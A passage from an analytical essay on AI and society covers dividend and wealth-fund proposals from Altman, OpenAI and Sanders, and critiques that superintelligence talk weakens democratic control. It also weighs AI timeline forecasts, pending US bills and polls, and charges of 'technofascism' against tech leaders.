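Only about $5,100 of the $13,600 would be cash. The other $8,500 would be shares, which makes the plan more radical than it looks. If companies gave the public 2.5% of their ownership every year, the public would own half of them after about 28 years, provided people kept their shares. Someone with a salary could keep them, but someone who had lost her job would have to sell them to buy food, and the buyer would most likely be richer. The people AI hurt most would therefore be the least likely to end up as owners.

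At the seminar, William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, said he loved the idea of making everybody an owner but worried that people could avoid the tax by moving their money into gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a yacht doesn't grow in value as a company does, so it mattered less if the tax missed it. He also warned that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

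### Who could stop the payments

Congress could repeal an ordinary law that set up the fund. Altman suggested a constitutional amendment that would fix the permitted range of the tax, but he gave a reason only for the maximum rate, which was to stop people from "consistently voting themselves more money". A minimum rate in the amendment would also protect the people receiving the money, since changing it would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

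Alaska shows why a minimum matters. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor halved the dividend to about $1,000. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that this was legal.

A translator whose agency halves her pay can stop working, which puts pressure on the agency if it still needs her. When the state halved their dividend, Alaskans had nothing to withhold except their votes. Votes may be enough to protect a dividend, though. Pensioners can't usefully strike either, but governments in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. So a dividend could be safe for a long time, but people living on it would depend much more on elections than wage earners do.

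### What the builders offer now

Altman has since moved further from cash payments and closer to ownership. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) reports that he told the podcaster Theo Von he "used to be really excited" about basic income but would now prefer a share in whatever AI creates. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that by May 2026 he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough. He favoured either a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute".

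In July 2026 news broke that OpenAI had offered to give the US government 5% of its shares to start such a fund. Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026) puts the stake at $42.6 billion and says that Altman wants Anthropic, Google and Meta to give 5% too. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the fund would rely on such gifts instead of taxpayers' money. Senator Bernie Sanders told Altman that this was nowhere near enough. Sanders's own bill would impose a one-off 50% tax on the shares of large AI companies, according to Сизов's *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (2026). Sanders expects it to create a $7 trillion fund.

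The table compares the three plans, using Altman's figure of 250 million adults and assuming a fund pays out 4% of its value each year.

| Plan | What the public receives | Per adult | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | $3.4 trillion every year | $13,600 every year | $13,600 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $42.6 billion once | $170 once | About $7 |
| Sanders, 2026 | $7 trillion once | $28,000 once | $1,120 |

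Nobody could live on any of these payments except the first. Even Sanders, who would take half of the AI industry, would pay people less than a tenth of what Altman promised in 2021. Altman's 2021 plan could pay more because it would have taxed almost every large company and all private land every year. The funds could grow enormously if AI companies do. But if AI's gains go mostly to the businesses and landowners that use it, a fund that holds only AI shares will miss most of them.

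A government that owns part of OpenAI also has a reason to want a high share price. Officials who delayed a profitable but dangerous model would cost the fund money. Сизов notes that the Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that the gift was also meant to maintain good relations with the administration and limit the political fallout. That is a reason to read the terms carefully, but a self-interested gift can still be worth accepting.

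OpenAI has also suggested help for people who still have jobs. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) includes higher taxes on capital, benefits that follow workers from job to job, and formal input for workers into how their employers use AI. The paper behind the list also proposes trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay, according to The Decoder. These ideas would give workers more than money, though formal input wouldn't let them block their employers' decisions. Most of the ideas also need governments or other employers to act. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics saw the paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

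In the plan it published with Amodei's June 2026 essay, Anthropic proposes expanding unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10%, and considering basic income or a national wealth fund if unemployment rises to levels never seen before. Tying the response to the level of unemployment is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but the argument about bargaining power implies that workers would be asking for the largest transfers just when employers least needed their labor.

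### Do people need jobs?

Some people on the left would be glad to see jobs disappear. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams call for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income, because they think people shouldn't have to sell their time to live. They share AI builders' hope of freedom from work but want everyone to benefit from the machines, rather than a few owners.

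They and the pledge's campaigners also expect an unconditional income to make workers stronger. A cleaner who can afford to quit is better placed to ask for higher pay. But this works only while her employer needs a cleaner, since threatening to leave has no effect on an employer who would rather have a robot. A basic income would therefore increase workers' bargaining power most if it came before machines could replace them.

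Many economists doubt that jobs will run out. At the seminar, Gale pointed out that people had stayed in work through 250 years of technological change. David Autor and colleagues found that around 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs of a kind that didn't exist in 1940. This is strong evidence against the view that machines always destroy more work than they create. It's weaker evidence about AGI, because people got those new jobs when no machine could do them, and a machine that outperforms people at most work might learn a new job as quickly as they do. Gale also worried about the speed of change, and said "I don't know" when he considered labour income falling to zero.

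Altman also expects new jobs, including some where customers want a human. But when someone at the seminar asked whether people would still have jobs that AI could do just as well, he said yes, and that these jobs wouldn't be what we now consider "economically necessary". People might enjoy such work and even earn something from it, but it would give them little bargaining power, because nobody would be in trouble if they stopped.

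Other critics object that a dividend, however large, can't replace what people get from work besides money. The economist Daniel Susskind calls this the "contribution problem". He told Altman that solidarity depends on people feeling that everyone is pulling their weight, and that a basic income may weaken this feeling. Altman agreed, and said people would also need "universal basic meaning".

The Catholic Church has made a similar argument for much longer. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly to honour Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended both private property and workers' right to form associations. He said that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II had written that work exists for the person, not the person for work. On this view, a job's value comes mainly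 from the fact that a human being does it, so the person's contribution still has value even if a machine does the job better.

Post-work thinkers can reply that many people, such as parents and volunteers, contribute without wages. Nobody thinks a retired nurse has stopped being useful when she looks after her grandchildren. Amodei would probably agree, since he thinks that finding meaning is more important than income and that policy can't directly provide meaning. But policy can recognise unpaid work. OpenAI's list includes direct support for carers, because OpenAI counts caregiving as "economically valuable work". Its charter uses the same phrase for the work that AGI will mostly do better than people.

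### Why employment figures can't reveal an aim

Employment figures over the next few years won't settle whether these visions side with owners against workers. If employment stays high, critics can say the machines aren't good enough yet to replace people, while builders can say the machines were always meant to help them. If employment falls, critics will feel vindicated, but it could also fall if a company sincerely wanted to help workers and its customers used the product to cut staff.

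Employment figures can test other claims, such as the economists' prediction of new work or Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs. Pay may be a better early warning than the number of jobs, because a translator who keeps all her clients but whose rate drops to one cent a word still counts as employed.

To learn a company's aims, we would have to look at its decisions, especially those that cost it money. Anthropic's sales contracts would show whether it really steers customers away from simply cutting staff. OpenAI could require its largest customers to consult their workers before using its products, without waiting for Congress to act on OpenAI's list of ideas. If it did and lost business as a result, that would be good evidence that the critics are wrong about its aims.

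## The claim that talk of superintelligence weakens democratic control

Workers who can no longer win a strike can still vote, so it matters what they get to vote on. In a December 2025 essay in *Noema*, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence removes the biggest decision, whether to build it at all, from public debate. His objection would apply even if the companies shared their profits with everybody.

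### Inevitability, emergency and guardians

He first argues that when executives declare that AGI is coming whether people like it or not, people who believe them stop asking whether anyone should build it. When technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He then argues that public deliberation seems dispensable if the machines might kill everyone, or if China might build them first. In an emergency people turn to whoever understands the danger, which here means the companies creating it. Their leaders become "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires a lot of capital, little regulation and few decision-makers.

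None of these steps follows automatically. Parliaments debate pensions even though old age is inevitable. Governments also use emergencies to take power away from companies. When war broke out in 1914, the British government took control of the railways, although the railway companies knew far more about running trains. So O'Sullivan has to show that people do reason this way about AI, not only that they could.

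*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says that people begin by assuming AGI will exist and end up treating it as a constraint on every other policy, when they should treat it as one outcome that governments may promote or avoid. Similarly, a council that treats a new airport as certain will discuss where to put the car parks, but not whether to build the airport.

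Their examples are weaker than their diagnosis. They quote Altman's statement that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI, but that isn't a claim that AGI is inevitable. They also quote MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI "effectively grind to a halt", which a law could bring about. Amodei's remark that stopping is "fundamentally untenable" would have been a better example.

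Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Amodei has since gone further towards restraint, calling for a global slowdown on 12 September 2026, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that the whole sequence took nine hours and describes the new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost".

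Executives who ask for a slower pace are no longer presenting the pace as inevitable, so this part of the criticism applies to them less than it did. But the episode supports another of O'Sullivan's points. If four men can agree in a day that AI development should slow down, its speed was a choice made without the involvement of any parliament.

The question of who chooses came up again on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, a commitment they want every leading laboratory to make. The same day, Andy Burnham, the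 British prime minister, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

All three want people to stay in control, but Altman and Brockman asked the laboratories to commit to this, while Burnham asked governments. The difference matters when people disagree about where a limit should be, because citizens who think a laboratory's limit is too loose can't vote out the people who set it.

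Even a company's own board may be unable to remove its chief executive. O'Sullivan recalls November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. This is good evidence that a guardian can be very hard to remove, but it is poor evidence about the effects of talk of superintelligence, because the dispute wasn't about that.

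### Who defines an acceptable risk

Carla Zoe Cremer, who described the scoring system at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, made a related complaint about the people who study human extinction in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field's most influential approach rests on moral values most people don't share, and that a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't define the risk for everyone else.

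Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential, including a future in which people survive but never develop the most advanced technology. If every country voted to ban superintelligence forever and everyone lived comfortably with roughly today's machines, many voters would call that a success, but it could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

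Loi and colleagues also object to how future lives are counted. If a trillion people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. They argue that nothing that affects only the present, including people's rights, can outweigh numbers this large. They are right that adding up lives in this way is a moral choice and that the arithmetic makes it look like a technical one. But there is a case for taking extinction seriously even if we count only people alive now, since the same reduction in risk would save 80 million of them in expectation.

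Voters can decide how much risk to accept, even if they can't settle how large the risk is. As O’Sullivan says, people don't need to understand combustion engines to debate transport policy. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about the size of the risk. National elections are also only a partial solution, since Americans can vote on what American laboratories may do but are only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.

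Cremer and Kemp also worry about the exceptional measures people might take to prevent a catastrophe. In 2019 Bostrom considered whether a civilisation might need to watch everyone constantly if technology ever made mass destruction easy enough for one person to carry out. This is the emergency reasoning that O'Sullivan fears, although Bostrom was a philosopher and was not selling an AI model.

### Does the benefit explain the story?

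O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence is really about profit, and that the fundamental question is who benefits from making us believe that AGI is coming. But someone who benefits from a prediction may still be making it because of the evidence.

The mechanism that a functional explanation needs could be a deliberate lie, but it can also work without one. Suppose ten umbrella sellers make honest guesses about the weather. Five usually expect rain and five usually expect sunshine, and shoppers buy umbrellas only from those who expect rain. After a year, the other five have gone out of business. All the remaining sellers sincerely predict rain, but they are the only ones left because predicting rain sold umbrellas, not because the weather changed.

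Philosophers disagree about whether a critic must find the mechanism before explaining a belief by its usefulness. G. A. Cohen argued that she needn't, since naturalists could see that animals' bodies suited their surroundings long before Darwin explained why. On his view, she would still need to show that the belief appears when it is useful and fades when it isn't. Jon Elster replied that such a pattern may be a coincidence, or that a third factor may cause both the belief and the benefit. September's call for a slowdown is hard to explain on either approach, since the leaders kept up their warnings when these seemed likely to slow their growth.

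Promises of AGI could plausibly weaken democratic control by attracting investors. O'Sullivan cites the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, but Microsoft also got models for its own products, which might have been reason enough to invest.

The mechanism is much weaker for warnings of catastrophe, because it isn't obvious why investors would reward a company for saying that its product might kill them. O'Sullivan answers that safety teams give companies moral cover, and that a rich movement pays people to study the danger and helps them into government. There is good evidence for the funding. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. Cremer has said that senior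 scholars privately feared that people who criticized leading effective altruists would lose their funding, though MacAskill responded to her paper by offering to support more criticism.

This could explain why the warnings spread. But a functional explanation requires the companies' gains to sustain the warnings, and a foundation could keep making these grants even if OpenAI earned no more money. The link between gains and warnings is closest at Anthropic, which took early investment from effective altruists and markets itself partly on safety.

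Anthropic is also the best example of a company that may have used its warnings to its own advantage. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft law that the company was circulating to members of Congress in October 2026. In Hashim's judgement, the draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Four months earlier, Amodei had asked for the government to be given the power to block such models. If Hashim is right, Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it get lawmakers' attention, and it used that attention to ask for weak rules. That would be a political use of the warnings, but it wouldn't explain why Amodei believed them.

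Loi and colleagues suggest that companies lose nothing by warning about superintelligence, because profits continue if the machines stay under control and no longer matter if they don't. This is true only as long as the warnings lead to no action. If they lead to a rule that companies need a licence before releasing a model, sales are delayed.

O'Sullivan also says the warnings distract governments from people AI is already harming, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by an algorithm. One of his main examples is a 2023 American executive order, which put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. The example is odd because those duties fell on the companies the talk is supposed to protect. Trump had also revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared.

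### If the forecasts are right

Even if people's interests fully explain why they predict superintelligence, it may still arrive. O'Sullivan accepts this in principle, since he says that his proposals don't depend on whether it does. But he also relies on doubts about its arrival. He compares the early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, and points out that researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century.

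The second point has become harder to defend. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo also forecasts when an AI will be so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than give it up. His middle estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

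In November the group moved its dates again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, two months after Amodei called for a slower pace. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that level by November was less than 4%.

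They now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of being able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The predicted date has come much closer instead of being repeatedly pushed back, and everyone can check the forecast at the end of 2027. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but it is no longer reasonable to call it only rhetoric.

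Even if Lifland and colleagues are exactly right about the dates, that doesn't settle whether a company, a president or a parliament should have the authority to switch on a superintelligence, just as an accurate flood forecast doesn't settle which villages to protect. They assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows down, and they urge people to slow down, first with an industry-wide pause and then with an international agreement.

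A true forecast may even make O'Sullivan's worry more serious, because a real emergency justifies more secrecy than an imaginary one. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards. Publishing the methods would have been reckless, but the public now has to rely on two companies and a few officials to say what the models can do.

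The forecasters have a milder version of the same problem. They rely partly on a chart Anthropic chose to share, which shows how much of its research AI has automated. They also rely on people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues warn may be too optimistic.

### Warnings that ask for more control

Many people who warn of catastrophe don't sell AI. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The groups wanted "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, independent auditors to check the models, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws.

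These groups accept that there is an emergency and conclude that the builders should have less authority. Their demands are close to O'Sullivan's own, since he suggests that developers could have to show that a system is safe before deploying it and that treaties could limit the most dangerous research. His account of what talk of superintelligence does therefore fits an executive who warns that AI could kill everyone and asks to be trusted much better than it fits a consumer group that gives the same warning and asks for regulation.

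### What legislators and voters want

Some elected politicians still consider the matter open. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most powerful AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
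| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Not directly |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards | Officials could cap the growth in capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act addresses the question that O'Sullivan says people have stopped asking. Hashim and colleagues think officials could use it to ban fully automated AI research.

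None of these bills is law, and Congress is slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its provisions would start in July 2028, when AI may already have overtaken the best human researchers. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, which would help. But a legislature can lose control of a technology because companies move faster than it does, even if no legislator believes the technology is inevitable. By this reasoning, a slowdown would be good for democracy whatever the executives' motives for proposing it.

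Elected leaders also disagree with each other. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under it, developers would have to report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage the risks. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump, speaking at the United Nations a few hours before Burnham, said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Democratic control needn't mean restraint, because an electorate could choose to race to build superintelligence.

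Most Americans seem to want AI to develop more slowly and stay under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but slightly under half said it about competing with China.

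These answers count against the idea that fear of runaway machines crowds out concern for workers. If eight in ten people hold each concern, at least six in ten must hold both. The answers are weaker evidence about whether people see AI as inevitable, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and also believe nobody can stop it.

The survey also found distrust of both parties, a reason for resignation that has little to do with talk of superintelligence. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. In Labow's comparison of the parties, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. If voters want tighter control but don't trust either party to provide it, the companies may keep making the decisions by default.

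## The claim that superintelligence projects serve the far right

Several books and essays from 2026 claim that some of the men who build or fund superintelligence want to get rid of democracy, and that their projects help the far right, meaning nationalist movements that would deny outsiders equal rights and free rulers from legal limits. Critics often call this alliance *technofascism*. The French essay *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme* says the word became commonplace after Musk, Thiel and Andreessen rallied behind Trump, and argues that it describes what everyone can already see without explaining much.

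### Three versions of the claim

In *End Times Fascism* (September 2026), the writers and activists Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor describe an alliance of religious extremists, technofascists and ethnonationalists, who define the nation by ancestry and want to keep migrants out. In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), Taylor said that the religious extremists want to hasten Armageddon so that Jesus will return, the technofascists are thrilled that a digital being might take over, and the ethnonationalists are fortifying the border and hoarding resources. She said all three think the world is headed for disaster and expect their own group to survive. Klein added that this alliance offers its followers only a bunker, whereas earlier fascists promised theirs a future after the violence.

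*Klein and Taylor at Colonus* (Alexander, 2026), an account of the book, names Altman, Musk, Amodei and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as prophets of this escape. That doesn't fit well with what Altman and Amodei have published. In the future Altman describes, people still swim in lakes, and Amodei hopes to cure diseases in the poorest countries. Altman did tell the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept guns, gold and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to, but people who prepare for a disaster don't usually want one. The description suits Musk better, because he wants a city on Mars in case life on Earth ends.

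One of the book's most concrete examples is Musk's Colossus supercomputer, which NPR's *'End Times Fascism' looks at supremacist groups uniting around end-of-the-world ideas* (2026) reports he put in Boxtown, a poor, mostly Black part of Memphis where many young people have asthma. According to the book, nitrogen dioxide there rose by 79% within months. If so, AI is harming poor people's health. But companies were putting refineries and rubbish dumps in such neighbourhoods long before anyone planned a superintelligence, so the example is weak evidence about the influence of apocalyptic beliefs.

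The journalist Gil Durán concentrates on a smaller group in *The Nerd Reich*, published in August 2026. In an interview with Mosley (2026), *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'*, he said that a few billionaires and venture capitalists had concluded that they should govern in place of democracy. According to Tanguay's review, also titled *The Nerd Reich*, Durán starts with *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), which predicted that the internet would make nations obsolete and free the elite from loyalty to any country. Thiel embraced the idea, and the investor Balaji Srinivasan later called for networks of corporate governments to replace democratic ones. Much of this history concerns cryptocurrency and private cities, so Durán could be right about these men and still have shown little about superintelligence.

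The critical theorist Alberto Toscano pays more attention to what companies build than to what their owners say. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe* (December 2026), he argues that Palantir, a data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded, reveals more about technofascism than Musk's provocations do. His earlier essay, *They Build to Dominate*, describes a $29.8 million contract to improve the software that American immigration officers use to find and deport people. The software lets officers sort people by hundreds of categories, including race, tattoos and employer's address.

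Each diagnosis implies a different remedy. Taking power away from a small circle would solve much of the problem if Durán is right, but if Toscano is right, new owners would inherit the same databases and customers. Klein and Taylor want to halt data centre construction and cap personal wealth, which would affect liberal billionaires as much as Musk.

### The builder, the funders and the bloggers

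Musk is the strongest case, because he builds AI and openly supports far-right politicians. He helped fund OpenAI, then founded a rival, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Maréchal (2026) points out in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* that when SpaceX went public in June, a major part of its pitch was that the industry was close to AGI or superintelligence. In 2025 Musk campaigned for the AfD, a German party that wants mass deportations, and made a gesture that many people took for a Nazi salute, though he denied it was one.

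Musk's politics may also have affected his product. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a myth Musk has promoted, in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and corrected it. Whoever made the change, the episode shows how easily one person's politics could reach millions of users, though it doesn't show that a laboratory under someone else would do the same.

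Thiel doesn't build superintelligence himself, but he invested early in DeepMind, backed OpenAI when it started, and gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. *Thinking About the 'Tech Fascists' and What to Do About Them* (Barrett, 2026) refers to the best-known evidence of his politics, a 2009 essay in which he wrote that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". By freedom he mostly meant freedom from taxes and regulation. He complained that welfare recipients and women were hard for libertarians to win over, though he later added that nobody should lose the vote. He hoped that people could escape politics through cyberspace, outer space or floating cities. The essay is hostile to democracy, but Thiel wanted to get away from the state rather than take it over, as Mussolini did.

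Thiel came closer to the subject of AI in private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025. According to press reports, he said that today's Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. He fears that such a person would use the threat of catastrophe to set up a world government. In *Silicon Valley’s Billionaire Cults Are Coming for Democracy*, an interview with Durán, Hayes (2026) calls this sort of Christian language "wrapping paper" for corporate fiefdoms. Whether or not Thiel is sincere, his argument makes regulating AI look like a step towards tyranny, which serves his interests as an investor. But it is still an argument against dictatorship, even if the dictatorship he fears is unlikely.

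Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin only comment on these matters. Land, a British philosopher, wrote *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), which cites Thiel's remark as a milestone and gave its name to an antidemocratic movement also known as neoreaction. The essay argues that democracy makes politicians pander to the masses until civilisation is reduced to a "convulsive feeding frenzy". Yarvin, a programmer and blogger whom Thiel has supported, wants to replace American democracy with something like a company run by a dictator. Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* quotes the subtitle of his 2021 post about monarchy, "It's not fascism. But it's still pretty based" ("based" is internet slang for admirably bold).

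Yarvin has also imagined a king who can switch every weapon on earth on or off. This idea is more relevant to AI than his views on monarchy, because kings have always depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire, and a ruler with such a switch would have much less to fear from a mutiny.

Jordan Carroll's *Speculative Whiteness* (2024) examines who gets to own the future in this kind of writing. Land divides humanity into "nerds" and "the masses", and says the nerds are automating the masses' work and so no longer need them. He also thinks the masses lack a low *time preference*, the willingness to give up something now for more later. White supremacists make the same claim about non-white people. If only some people can plan ahead, it seems to follow that the future should belong to them.

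Carroll finds the same attitude among science-fiction readers of the 1940s, who joked that "fans are slans", referring to the superior mutants in A. E. van Vogt's novel *Slan*. One of them, Claude Degler, took the idea seriously and proposed breeding fans together in the Ozarks, but other fans quickly turned on him. Carroll adds that left-wing writers used mutants too, and that the far right often misreads these stories. For example, the white nationalist Richard Spencer admires Khan, the genetically superior dictator who is the villain in *Star Trek*.

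This is good evidence about Land and Spencer. It is relevant to the people building superintelligence only if they also think that some groups are unfit to share the future. Altman and Amodei say they want everyone to benefit. Caring about the distant future doesn't by itself put anyone on the far right, since environmentalists care about it too.

Andreessen funds AI companies through his investment firm. Near the end of his manifesto, he paraphrases the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's 1909 Futurist Manifesto without naming it. Marinetti called for poetry to be a violent attack on unknown forces. Andreessen replaces poetry with technology, which he says must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Marinetti also glorified war, and in 1919 he joined Mussolini's new Fascist movement.

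The borrowing is deliberate, since Andreessen lists Marinetti among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Land is also on the list, but so are Bertrand Russell, who was a socialist, and Brad DeLong, an economist who worked for Bill Clinton. The manifesto also names authoritarianism as an enemy. Andreessen shares Marinetti's love of struggle and speed, but this passage isn't enough to show that he shares Marinetti's later politics.

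### Testing the word

The historian Robert Paxton gave one of the most widely used definitions of fascism in *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004). Klein and Taylor adopt it for the fascism of the last century, according to McManus's *Boom, Boom, Boom…A Review of Klein and Taylor’s End Times Fascism*. McManus thinks people overuse the word "fascism" but credits the pair with reading more of the scholarship than most. Paxton defines fascism by how people behave, so a manifesto alone can't meet his definition. The table compares each part of the definition with the evidence.

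| Part of Paxton's definition | Evidence from the technology industry | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with decline, humiliation or victimhood | Musk on the extinction of the West; Palantir posters announcing a "moment of reckoning" for it | Particular men and Palantir |
| Cults of unity, energy and purity | Energy in Andreessen's manifesto, purity in Land's writing, hardly any unity | Particular men |
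| A mass party of nationalist militants | None; Trump's movement comes closest | Politicians and their supporters |
| Collaboration with traditional elites | Government contracts, posts and political donations | Many companies, including AI laboratories |
| Abandoning democratic liberties | Yarvin's monarchy, Thiel's 2009 essay | Particular men; Amodei argues the opposite |
| Violence without ethical or legal restraint | Palantir's head, Alex Karp, praises software that brings "violence and death to our enemies" | Karp, though praising military force isn't the same as rejecting all restraint |
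| Internal cleansing and external expansion | Software for mass deportation | The government and its suppliers |

The lack of a mass party matters most. Fascists filled the streets with uniformed supporters, which a few billionaires can't do. S-USIH (2025), the blog of the Society for US Intellectual History, mentions that Paxton began calling Trumpism fascist after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. But he was judging Trump's movement, and his judgement doesn't automatically apply to AI laboratories.

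If Paxton is right about Trump, the technology leaders look more like the elites in his definition of fascism than like the militants. Many of the German and Italian conservatives who helped Hitler and Mussolini into office weren't fascists but thought they could use the fascists and control them. Comparing technology leaders to these conservatives is a serious charge, and it could apply to an executive who has never read Land. But unlike a fascist purpose built into the technology, this tie to fascism depends on who is in government.

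Klein and Taylor can reply that Paxton described the fascism of the last century. *The end times will continue (until morale improves)* (Pothast, 2026) reports that they don't expect today's fascism to look the same, and that they call fascism "capitalism with bared teeth". Toscano also dislikes judging the present by its resemblance to the 1930s, as he discusses in *a conversation on late fascism*. They are right that new fascists might not wear uniforms. But "capitalism with bared teeth" would also describe a Victorian mine owner who sent for the army to break a strike, and hardly anyone would call him a fascist. Such a broad definition makes an accusation of fascism easier to prove but much less informative.

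Some people who study the far right would rather not use the word "fascism". Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Worse than Fascism*, proposes "techno-oligarchy" instead and argues that the two differ in three ways. Fascists put the nation or race above everything, while techno-oligarchs reject duties to any group. Techno-oligarchs attack anyone who tries to supervise them, rather than persecuting people for what they are. Fascists also promised a future to all their followers, but life extension would go to those who could pay.

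Shekhovtsov considers techno-oligarchy more dangerous than fascism and thinks that calling it fascism could lead people to resist it less effectively. Someone watching for book burnings, for example, might not notice an algorithm that hides certain articles. His contrasts with fascism fit Thiel's essay well but fit Musk less well, because Musk's warnings about white genocide are about race. Shekhovtsov also says he is describing where the logic of techno-oligarchy leads, not crimes anyone has already committed, so his comparison with fascism is partly a prediction.

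### How united the alliance is

Klein and Taylor's argument depends on the three groups having more in common than a connection to President Trump. In her *Texas Observer* review, *Can We Survive Naomi Klein's Depiction of 'End Times Fascism'?*, Lee (2026) finds that the book's section on AI supports their thesis best and that the link to anti-immigrant movements is weaker. She also thinks the book fails to tie the groups back to Trump and the government, which leaves readers unsure whom to oppose.

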